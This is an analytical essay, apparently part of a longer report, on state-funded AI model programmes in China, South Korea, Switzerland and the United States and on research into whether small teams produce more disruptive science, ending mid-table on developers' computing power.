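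A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's risky years, and state investors bought in when it was already worth tens of billions of dollars. This is almost the reverse of Mariana Mazzucato's account, in which the state takes the early risk and private investors arrive once the technology works. The Chinese state did take early risks on the Beijing academy and Zhipu, and it could benefit from DeepSeek later without having picked it in 2023.

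Liang may well keep control of DeepSeek. But the team that built V3 and R1 was independent in a fairly strict sense, and it will be harder to say that of the team that trains models with the October money.

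## State-backed AI model projects since 2025

China's state investors bought into DeepSeek after it had succeeded. South Korea, Switzerland and the United States have recently committed public money at a much earlier stage. South Korea runs a knockout competition in which companies compete for access to chips. Swiss public universities trained a model on a public supercomputer. The American Genesis Mission links national laboratories with AI companies and pays for scientific projects that use AI. The organisers announced all three before their results were known, so survivorship bias is less of a problem than in a history of past breakthroughs.

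### Reaching the frontier or having a model of one's own

Governments fund AI models for two reasons, and often cite both. One is to reach the frontier, which means matching or beating the best models in the world. The other is sovereignty, which means having a model that is good enough for the country's needs and that no foreign government or company can take away. A project that falls far short of the frontier can still achieve sovereignty.

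The case for sovereign AI got stronger in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

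Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can control where a model runs, how people use it and what happens to their data. They doubt most countries can train frontier models as fast as the leaders, because the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power and the cost of the leading models keeps rising.

A country can also get part of the benefit cheaply by downloading a foreign open-weight model. Nobody can switch off a copy that runs on a domestic computer, but its developer can stop releasing new versions, and a country that has only ever downloaded models may have nobody who could train a replacement. A sovereign model should therefore be compared with the best foreign model its users could download for free, and it has to offer something extra, such as better Korean or local expertise.

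### South Korea's knockout competition

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition in 2025 to develop foundation models, general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. The ministry wanted the models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading models of the previous six months, which is close to a frontier aim. It also had a sovereignty aim, which was for the teams to train their models from scratch instead of adapting foreign ones.

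The ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud (part of the internet company Naver), NC AI (part of the games company NC), SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the start-up Upstage. It planned to test them about every six months until two remained. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud had used a component from one of Alibaba's models to process images. The ministry ruled that this was not independent enough, which suggests that reaching the frontier was not its only goal.

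The ministry then held an extra selection to fill the gap and admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif therefore had about six months in the competition before the second evaluation, compared with about a year for its rivals.

Most of the public support comes as chips. In the third stage, from late 2026 into early 2027, each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. An official quoted by 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]* estimated that renting them for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won (about $90 million) in total.

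At 40% of their theoretical speed, a realistic rate for training, 1,000 of these chips could do roughly 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. That is about four times the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3. But V3 came out in December 2024, and the compute used to train frontier models would have grown about 15-fold between then and August 2026 if it kept growing fivefold a year. The support is enough to train a good model, but probably not to catch up with frontier models.

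### How the best model on the benchmarks lost

The second evaluation, in August 2026, allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to experts' judgements and 25 to users' judgements. Of the benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis index and 15 from tests by a Korean government agency, the NIA. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) reports that the index combines nine tests, including physics problems, programming and using software tools for banking tasks. The user points were split between AI professionals, who controlled 15, and a panel of 185 members of the public, who controlled ten.

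The table combines the index scores with the ministry's full results, which 최, 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

| Team | Score on the index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
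| Motif Technologies | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated, although the ministry said its model ranked tenth in the world on the index and was the best from outside the United States and China.

Motif scored 16 points more than LG on the index, but the index made up only a quarter of the total score, so this lead added about four points. Motif lost 2.4 points to LG on the experts' scores and 4.8 on the users' scores.

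The published scores suggest that the users' scores decided who left. On benchmarks and experts' scores alone, LG would have gone out with 50.1 points, behind Upstage with 51.8, Motif with 51.7 and SK Telecom with 51.5. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, said instead that the gaps were too small for any one category to have been decisive. He also said that the public panel had not affected the result, which suggests that the AI professionals' scores did.

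The ministry cited usability and practical use as its reasons. Ryu called Motif's technology world-class but said its model did worse on both. The ministry credited SK Telecom with large-scale commercial use, LG with reliability and risk management, and Upstage with connecting its model to the web portal Daum and working with a Korean chip designer. Some people suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis checked at the ministry's request and found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

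Motif filed a formal objection. Kim Kyung-man, a senior official, replied that the ministry had given usability more weight to serve the project's purpose, and that the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). In October the same three teams were still in the third stage.

### What the state selected for

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has conceded that many workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*). Bae thinks the next goal should be a model that people choose to use, more than a few extra points on a benchmark. The ministry's reasoning is sensible if the aim is sovereignty, because a Korean model that Korean companies don't want to use gives the country little independence.

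If the aim is to reach the frontier, the decision looks much worse, because the ministry dropped the team closest to it. Adding up marks across many criteria favours teams with no serious weakness. Upstage came second overall without coming first in any category. A new method often has one striking strength and obvious flaws. A panel of users would probably have marked down DeepSeek's R1-Zero too, because its answers were hard to read. The kind of investor James Evans recommends would accept such flaws for a small chance of something exceptional.

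However, one close result among four teams is weak evidence that governments always choose this way. Upstage is also a start-up, so the ministry did not simply prefer large companies. Six months earlier, the ministry had admitted Motif to the same state programme as the other teams, so Motif was not an outsider that the state had overlooked.

The usability scores are also hard to interpret. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), an executive at a Korean data company says that such scores depend partly on the interface and tools around a model, which can hide the quality of the model itself. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted to replace users' impressions with repeatable measurements, such as response time and running cost. Lee also warned against giving a foreign index more than 20–30% of the marks, because public money would then be spent on raising models' ranks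 on a foreign leaderboard. The index had 25% of the marks in August, so by Lee's standard the ministry had not obviously given it too little weight.

The ministry plans to change the tests again for the third evaluation. Kim said the field had moved towards AI agents, difficult reasoning and programming during the second, so the ministry would agree on a "moving target" with the teams. Japan's planners in the 1980s could have benefited from being able to change their targets this way. But changing the tests makes it harder for teams to prepare, and several of the experts wanted clearer criteria earlier.

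### How close the Korean models came

In October 2026 the fifth-best model on the Artificial Analysis index scored 54. Two months earlier, the three surviving Korean models had scored between 31 and 37, or 57–69% of that, and Motif had scored 47, or 87%. By this rough measure, none met the original 95% target. These figures show only that the gap was large, because index points are not proportional to ability and Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index.

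The competition was a better attempt to catch up than this suggests. Reflection AI, the American start-up that raised about $4.6 billion, scored 30 with its first model in October. All four Korean teams had scored higher in August, with public support that was tiny by comparison. Earlier work partly explains their results, since LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had built language models before the competition.

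### A second Korean project for the frontier

In early October 2026 the ministry announced a separate project called Frontier AI. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. Private investors have to match the government's money.

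Ryu said the ministry had asked companies and experts whether it could close the gap by giving more chips to teams in a knockout competition. They agreed that it needed to concentrate its resources instead. In the interview 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu said competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic and aimed for a level close to the best Chinese models.

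So even the project with "frontier" in its name aims for second place, and the standard it must reach is also rising quickly. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, Korea had not yet chosen who would build a Korean rival.

The ministry first considered giving this money to the two winners of the existing competition. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, reported that the ministry switched to an open call because giving each company ten times as many chips would have looked like favouritism. It also decided to buy a stake instead of giving a grant. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition politician, still worried that the project could give a favoured group a monopoly. He put its funding at 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private money.

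This is a drawback of concentrating resources. The competition spread its support over several teams, so the ministry could misjudge one and still have the others. With Frontier AI, it will have a better chance of training a strong model but will depend much more on choosing the right company. Private investors who risk their own money may help it avoid a bad choice, provided they don't invest mainly to please the government.

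Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, with 9.4 trillion won for AI, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026). The ministry had planned to invite applications for Frontier AI as soon as the budget passed and to choose a recipient around February 2027. It expects to pick the competition's last two teams in the same month. Start-ups can apply for Frontier AI, so Motif may get another chance.

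### Apertus, a model from public universities

Switzerland's Apertus came out in September 2025. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They wanted a model that anyone could inspect and that respected copyright and data protection law. They released the weights along with the code, the intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data, so Apertus is open source as well as open-weight.

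The researchers chose the goal and methods themselves, so Apertus is closer to undirected publicly funded research than to a national programme, although few research grants include access to a supercomputer. The wider Swiss AI Initiative received about 20 million francs from the body that oversees the federal universities, and time on Alps, the national supercomputer. Training the larger version of Apertus took about 6 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that would cost around $12 million.

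The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Apertus was clearly weaker than DeepSeek's V3, a model nine months older, despite using nearly twice the training compute. Its developers compared it with Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024. On the Artificial Analysis index, it ranked well below other open-weight models of similar size and far below the frontier models.

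The difference arises partly because Apertus, unlike V3, does not use a mixture of experts. The first Apertus, unlike R1, also did not reason at length before answering. A shortage of computing power can't explain the difference.

Some of the difference resulted from deliberate choices. The Swiss researchers removed text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to use it, including text collected before the owners objected. They also left a small share of the tokens out of the training objective, which makes it harder for the model to memorise passages. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, and a test in English measures little of what a model learns from that text.

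Apertus succeeded by its own aim. It is an unusually open model with carefully documented data, and dozens of people at public institutions learned how to train a large model. It is weaker as a source of sovereignty, because a Swiss company that only wants a capable model on its own computers can download a better one from China. Apertus is more useful to an organisation that must be able to show where its model's training data came from.

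### The Genesis Mission

The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The Department of Energy runs the mission and, in *The Genesis Mission* (2025), calls the goal a "scientific platform" that would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments with AI. A new general-purpose model is not the main goal. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia.

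This design leaves frontier AI development to companies. The United States already has several of the world's leading AI developers, so the government has little reason to worry about sovereignty in Korea's sense and can concentrate on using those developers' models. For the same reason, the mission has no place on the Artificial Analysis index, and its results cannot be meaningfully compared with Motif's 47 points.

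In *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, Washenko (2026) reported that the Genesis Mission totalled $5 billion, with contributions from several federal agencies. Nvidia invested the same amount in a single company, Safe Superintelligence, that month.

By October 2026 the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. (The department now calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", which does not mean that the AI outperforms people at everything.) Universities lead most of the projects with larger awards, and national laboratories lead others. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private fusion company, leads one and is to build a computer simulation of its experimental reactor.

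Officials set the broad challenges and pick the winners, but teams propose their own projects. This arrangement is much looser than the 1980s Strategic Computing programme because most of the 297 projects can fail without holding up the rest.

One award that could matter a great deal for AI went to a team led by the University of California San Diego, which plans to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that others can train models on it. RNA is a molecule related to DNA, and predicting its shape is much like the protein problem that AlphaFold 2 tackled. Like the Protein Data Bank, the RNA database could become valuable to others even if the team's own models perform poorly.

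So far the mission has mostly awarded funding, which has yet to produce results. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told Zhang that reports of his office diverting research funds to it were wrong. Gil is also responsible for the budget in question, so independent accounts would be better evidence than his denial. If the reports are right, any assessment of the mission should also consider what the researchers who lost funding would have discovered.

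### Why these results are provisional

Rankings change quickly. In the Korean competition's first evaluation, in January 2026, LG had the best benchmark score, 33.6 out of 40, but seven months later it had the worst. The evaluation in February 2027 may change the order again.

The benefits of training people on a project may take even longer to appear. Moonshot, whose founder's earlier company had worked on PanGu-α, now makes one of the models that Korea wants to match. An engineer from Motif or Apertus might do something similar in 2030, but in 2026 it is too early to count that as a benefit or rule it out.

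Early success can also mislead, as it did with Wu Dao 2.0. The Genesis Mission's ten-year goal is hard to measure, so its managers could announce impressive projects for years before anyone knew whether science had become more productive.

The most informative evidence on Korea's sovereignty aim will be whether companies there switch from Chinese models to Korean ones. 김 reports that Korean AI companies and academics now want the government to create early demand by buying domestic AI. Such purchases may help the AI companies survive, but they would also make the evidence harder to interpret, because a ministry that has paid for a model has reasons to use it even if a free Chinese one works better.

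## Studies of team size and originality

Sociologists of science can compare millions of teams, because nearly every scientific paper lists its authors and the earlier work it draws on. James Evans's advice to funders rests on one such comparison, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019). It covers 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, 5 million American patents and 16 million software projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share and copy code.

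"Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology", published in Nature in 2019, concluded that small teams tend to open new directions and large teams tend to develop existing ones. Computer science was one of the few fields in its data where the pattern did not hold consistently. Other researchers have disputed the conclusion, and the two sides were still debating it in papers in October 2026.

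### The disruption index

The disruption index is based on what later papers cite. If a paper replaces earlier work, people should cite it alone. If it extends earlier work, they should cite both. The formula is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ counts later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ counts those that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and nₖ counts those that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. If these counts are 60, 20 and 20, then D = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. The index runs from −1, for a paper that purely develops earlier work, to 1, for one that completely replaces it.

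Wu and colleagues compare two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. A 1987 paper that introduced a new model of how complex systems organise themselves scores 0.86, because most later papers cite it without the earlier work it drew on. A 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that physicists had predicted in the 1920s, scores −0.58, because later papers nearly always cite the older work too. The 1995 experiment won a Nobel Prize, so a low score does not mean a paper is unimportant.

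They also checked the index against expert opinion by asking 20 scientists to name disruptive and developing papers in their fields. The scores mostly agreed with the scientists' choices. Papers that had won their authors a Nobel Prize averaged 0.10, which is in the top 2% of papers.

One software project counted as citing another if one of its main programmers had copied the other's code. Many items in the three collections had no usable links, so the comparisons cover 24 million articles, 2.5 million patents and only 26,900 software projects.

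### What changed with team size

As teams grew from one member to 50, the average disruption rank fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Among solo papers, 8.6% were in the top 5% for disruption, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. But ten-author papers were 50% more likely to be among the most cited.

Unconventional scientists may prefer to work alone, which could explain why small teams produce more disruptive work. To test this, Wu and colleagues used software to work out which papers belonged to the same person, then compared each scientist's papers with one another, allowing for the year and the broad field. The same people did less disruptive work in larger teams, and Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from team size itself.

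This is much better than comparing different people, but scientists also choose different projects for different teams. A physicist might write up a speculative idea alone and then join 20 colleagues to run an expensive experiment. The comparison can't show what would happen if a funder split those 21 people into seven groups of three. Also, roughly a fifth of the software's matches were wrong when checked against researchers with known identities.

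Wu and colleagues also looked at 478,000 papers that acknowledged money from five public funders in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. Small teams with this money were no more disruptive than large ones, and the average funded paper ranked in the bottom 31% for disruptiveness. This complicates the case for governments handing out many small grants. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be too cautious, that applicants may write cautious proposals to please them, or that teams may feel bound to a plan once it has been funded. The reviewers who turned down ImageNet fit the first explanation.

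But these papers came out between 2004 and 2014, so they had little time to collect citations. Wu and colleagues also found that work by small teams takes longer to get noticed, so the small teams with grants may look better in another decade.

### Why computer science is an exception

The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, while the study's database, the Web of Science, contained only journal articles.

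The study of 42 million articles contains almost no information about the kind of team that builds frontier AI models, since fewer than 1% of the AI articles in its database had more than six authors. It also omits AlexNet, because that paper appeared at a conference, and the transformer, because it came three years after the data end.

The GitHub projects are closer to AI, but 69% of them had the maximum score of 1. A project gets that score automatically if others copy it and the data contain no earlier project it copied from. Applying Evans's findings to AI therefore means extrapolating from other sciences. The extrapolation may be a good one, but the original data cannot confirm it.

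### The dispute over reference lists

The main technical objection to the index is that large teams cite more earlier work, and a longer reference list can lower a paper's score whatever the paper contains. Suppose the example paper with a score of 0.4 had also cited a famous paper that 900 other later papers cite. Then nₖ would rise from 20 to 920, and D would fall from 0.4 to 40 / 1,000 = 0.04.

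Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, tested how the number of references affects a paper's disruption score. They used articles from the journal PNAS, which began publishing some of its articles in a longer, online-only format in 2011. The longer articles had 39% more references, but similar numbers of authors and citations. Their disruption scores were closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

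Petersen and his co-authors then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, allowing for the number of references and citations. After this adjustment, disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference in disruption between articles with two authors and those with 25 was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which they consider too small to matter for science policy.

They also object to percentiles, because most papers score so close to zero that a tiny change in D can move a paper far up or down the ranking. In the 2019 study, for example, review articles averaged −0.0009 and the research they reviewed averaged 0.0008. This gap of 0.0017, on a scale from −1 to 1, amounts to 31 percentile points. A fall of 70 points for papers is therefore less dramatic than it sounds.

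Lingfei Wu, the first author of the 2019 study, replied with two co-authors in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They noticed that Petersen's group had counted only the citations from a paper's first five years. They reproduced the positive result with the same statistical model, then ran the model on older papers with more years of citations. The advantage of small teams reappeared with about ten years of citations and remained at 20 and 25 years. This answers the claim that the effect reverses direction, but not the complaint that it is small.

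It also makes the index hard to use in a field that moves as fast as AI. The transformer paper will not be ten years old until 2027, nor DeepSeek's R1 paper until 2035.

### Missing references

Databases also sometimes lose a paper's reference list. nⱼ and nₖ are then both zero, so the paper scores exactly 1 if anyone cites it. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, used this to challenge a separate claim, that science as a whole has become less disruptive since 1945. They checked 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 had some. Such errors are more common among older papers, which tend to have fewer authors, so the errors could also make small teams look more disruptive.

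Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defended their claim about science as a whole in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They reported that a fifth of the papers they could match from their critics' data were not research. The data included 456 For Dummies guides and several books about Captain Underpants. The decline remained when they removed everything without references. They found 48 of the 100 checked papers in the Web of Science, where 45 had their references properly recorded. Wu, Wang and Evans used the Web of Science for their articles, so missing references are probably a smaller problem for their result than for studies that use other databases.

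### The October 2026 exchange

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the 2019 result. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those in solo-authored papers. When they recalculated D, it rose with team size, even when they counted 30 years of citations. They acknowledge that deleting references changes which earlier papers count towards D, so this is a test of the measure and not proof that adding people makes a team more original.

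They also proposed a new measure, 1D, which calculates the index against one reference at a time and averages the results. They tested both measures on papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs, including two sets from computer science. The figures below show how often each measure ranked a recognised paper above an ordinary one. Random ranking would do so 50% of the time.

| Recognised papers | Number | Standard index | 1D |
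| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing Award, computing's highest honour | 38 | 79% | 94% |
| Test of Time awards, for computer science papers that proved influential | 276 | 55% | 94% |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 73% | 98% |

By the new measure, the average score rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, arguing that 1D classes nearly every important paper as disruptive. Of the 107 Nobel-winning papers with a negative score on the standard index, 106 had a positive score on 1D. The Bose–Einstein condensation paper scored −0.55 on the standard index in their data and +0.61 on 1D.

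Suppose 1,000 papers cite a famous paper, and only 100 cite one of the more obscure works in its reference list. At most 100 papers can cite both, so the famous paper's score against that reference is at least (900 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.8. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and the obscure ones raise the paper's average score.

This seems a serious flaw because it means 1D partly measures how much more popular a paper is than the work it cites, which would help 1D pick out prizewinners. Larger teams also get more citations, so popularity may partly explain their higher 1D scores.

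Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). Papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% with the lowest D, especially when they had ten or more authors. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it does not directly test whether small teams produce more of the highly disruptive papers, which is the question that matters most for breakthroughs.

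The two groups disagree on whether D falls as reference lists get longer, although both took their papers from the same database, OpenAlex. Huang and Xie find a steep fall up to about 30 references, while Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend in a smaller set of journal articles. Until somebody explains the difference, the advantage of small teams is a plausible finding of uncertain size. In computer science, the standard index did little better than chance at identifying the 276 Test of Time papers, but did reasonably well on the 38 Turing Award papers.

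### University and company teams in AI

Liang and colleagues counted well-known models and found that the leading ones had shifted from universities to companies. They also studied AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020, a kind of publication that the 2019 study did not include.

Papers by company teams scored 42% higher on the disruption index, on average, than papers by university teams. Because scores cluster around zero, this large relative difference may be small in absolute terms. Company papers from 2015 were also 74% more likely to be among the most cited 10%. Liang and colleagues suggest that companies often propose new network designs that make older ones obsolete, and that they have more data, computing power and staff.

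University papers did better on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusual the combinations in a paper's reference list were. In 2020 the typical university paper scored 2.8 times as high as the typical company paper. Novelty depends on a paper's own references, whereas disruption depends on what later researchers do. A paper that combines ideas in an unusual way may therefore have little influence on later work, and a fairly conventional design can replace earlier ones if it works well enough.

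Liang and colleagues also provide some direct evidence on team size in AI. In their statistical models, larger teams had more citations and more novel combinations of references, even after the researchers controlled for field, year, the authors' seniority and whether they worked at a university or a company. The researchers did not run the same test for disruption, so this does not contradict Wu, Wang and Evans outright. But it does not support the idea that small AI teams are generally more original.

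Average disruption in AI also rose sharply after 2010, while teams were growing. Park and colleagues cite several other studies that found rising disruption in young fields, including AI. Neural networks were replacing older methods at the time, and papers about them would have scored well whatever the size of the team, so the timing doesn't show that bigger teams caused the rise.

Collaboration between universities and companies did not combine the advantages of both. When company researchers were the first and last authors, who usually lead the work, the papers had more impact and less novelty, like those of company teams. When academics led, the reverse was true. Such collaborations are also fairly rare. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found that joint papers appeared only about a quarter to a third as often as they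 would if authors teamed up at random.

### From three authors to 3,295

What counts as a small team in AI has changed a lot. According to *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026), solo papers outnumbered co-authored ones at the main language-processing conferences from 1979 to 1986, but in recent years 99% of papers have had more than one author. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) shows that the average number of authors per paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024 at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where AlexNet and the transformer appeared. Reference lists grew from about 11 entries to 61 by 2022, so the dispute over reference lists affects any comparison of old and new AI papers.

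Maganur and Kejriwal followed the most recent part of this trend in 127,000 AI papers that researchers had posted online, usually before peer review.

| Authors' employers | Average authors, 2021 | Average authors, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities only | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Companies only | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Both | 5.7 | 7.0 |

These averages are still small because most AI papers do not describe frontier models, whose reports can have much longer author lists. The AlexNet paper had three authors, the transformer paper had eight, and the GPT-3 paper had 31. DeepSeek's V3 report credits around 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists 3,295, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. DeepSeek's team was therefore small only by the standards of 2025. About 98% of the articles in the 2019 study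 had ten authors or fewer, so it provides very little evidence on whether teams of 200 are more original than teams of 3,000.

Author counts are also a poor measure of how many people did the research. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives the example of a paper with 100 authors that summarises a set of competitions, where it is customary to list every participant. In Google's author list, the initials of the first 43 names spell out a message, so their order cannot show who contributed most. In 2026 OpenAI published a paper with the company as the only author. AI agents add to the problem, because a few people can now use them for work that once needed many colleagues.

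### What citations leave out

A small team is not necessarily an independent one. By author count, the transformer came from a small team at Google, while DeepSeek's V3 came from a large team at an independent start-up. Using author count to separate independent teams from incumbents would misclassify both.

Employers' names do little to distinguish small independent teams from national programmes. Liang and colleagues put Google and OpenAI in the same category. When Maganur and Kejriwal had to rely on email addresses, they counted government, military and national laboratory addresses as academic, so a laboratory at the centre of a national programme would be grouped with universities.

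Finding out who paid is even harder. The Web of Science began recording funders in 2008, and only 11% of the articles that Wu, Wang and Evans collected have this information. An acknowledgement names the agency but usually not the terms of the funding. Researchers could thank DARPA in the same words for a grant to pursue their own idea or for a contract to build part of a system that officials had designed.

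Companies also keep much of their best work secret. OpenAI never published the training method behind o1, so there is no paper to score, and the citations for trained reasoning models go to DeepSeek and others who described their methods. Citation counts can be misleading even for published reports, because researchers may cite a model simply because they tested it. Citations can show that a paper changed what other people wrote about, but not how much more capable a system became.

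The data also leave out failures. Wu, Wang and Evans had to exclude the third of articles that nobody had cited, and no database covers projects that teams abandoned before writing anything. If small projects fail more often than large ones, this survivorship bias makes small teams look better than they are.

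## Counts of leading models and computing power

Lists of AI models can include systems that citation counts miss because their training methods are unpublished, such as OpenAI's o1. The most widely used list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, takes its model counts from Epoch AI.

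The list has 95 "notable" models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 92%. Universities made one, companies and universities made five together, and two came from other organisations. American institutions helped make 50 models, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones five. A model whose authors work in several countries can count towards each country's total.

### How a model gets on the list

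Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it advances the state of the art, usually on a recognised benchmark, or has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or unusual historical importance. (Epoch AI's main database page still gives a threshold of 1,000 citations.) Staff can also add models they consider equally notable.

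A model also qualifies if it cost at least $1 million to train or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. If the record were $500 million, any model that cost $5 million would qualify, regardless of its performance. This test and the one for monthly users both favour companies, so industry's 92% is partly a result of the definition.

The early count also puts universities at a disadvantage. The AI Index used the list as it stood on 12 February 2026, which gave models from 2025 little time to collect 5,000 citations. Some academic models may be added later, but companies made 87 models and universities made one, so it would take a great many additions to change the overall result.

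### Young companies against old ones

Like Liang and colleagues, the AI Index groups incumbents and start-ups together as "industry". But it also charts the 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025, and these organisations are easy to sort by age.

| Group | Notable models in 2025 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies founded since 2015 | OpenAI 19, Anthropic 7, xAI 5, DeepSeek 4, Moonshot 3, Z.ai 3, MiniMax 2 | 43 |
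| Older companies | Google 12, Alibaba 11, LG 4, ByteDance 3, Meta 3, Nvidia 2, Ant Group 1, Baidu 1 | 37 |
| Universities and non-profits | Tsinghua University 4, University of Illinois 3, three others with 1 each | 10 |

The young companies' lead is recent. In the AI Index's chart for 2014 to 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have 72 models between them, while eight older companies have 408, including 191 from Google. The other young companies made too few models over that period to appear in the chart.

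The lead is also fragile. At least seven of the 87 industry models came from companies outside the top 20. If older companies made all seven, the older group would lead by 44 to 43. A model with several makers can also count once for each. For example, Epoch credits GLM-4.6 to both Z.ai and Tsinghua.

Some of these classifications are debatable. ByteDance was founded in 2012 and was a start-up when AlexNet appeared, but it was a very large company long before 2025. LG's AI laboratory opened in 2020 but belongs to an old industrial group, and it is one of the three teams left in South Korea's state competition. Z.ai is young but grew out of a state-backed project. The classification of OpenAI, founded in December 2015, affects the count most. If it counted as an old company, the older group would lead by 56 to 24.

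### Which models set records

A simple count gives every model the same weight. Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. In the September 2026 version, 18 models since GPT-4 in March 2023 had the highest score to date when they were released. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. No Chinese company, university or government project set a record.

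OpenAI's lead on this measure is probably exaggerated, because it releases many versions of its models and some of them barely beat the previous record. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scored 150.3 to GPT-5's 150.0, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Even so, two companies founded since 2015 set 16 of the 18 records.

DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, a month after o1 scored 142.7. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so R1 was two or three months behind the frontier. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when the record was 162.5, a gap of about four months. On this evidence, the young Chinese companies can follow the leaders closely but have not overtaken them.

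### How small are the young companies?

The young companies that set records are no longer small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. The unit is the H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard for AI training in 2023 and 2024.

| Developer | Equivalent number of H100s | 90% interval |
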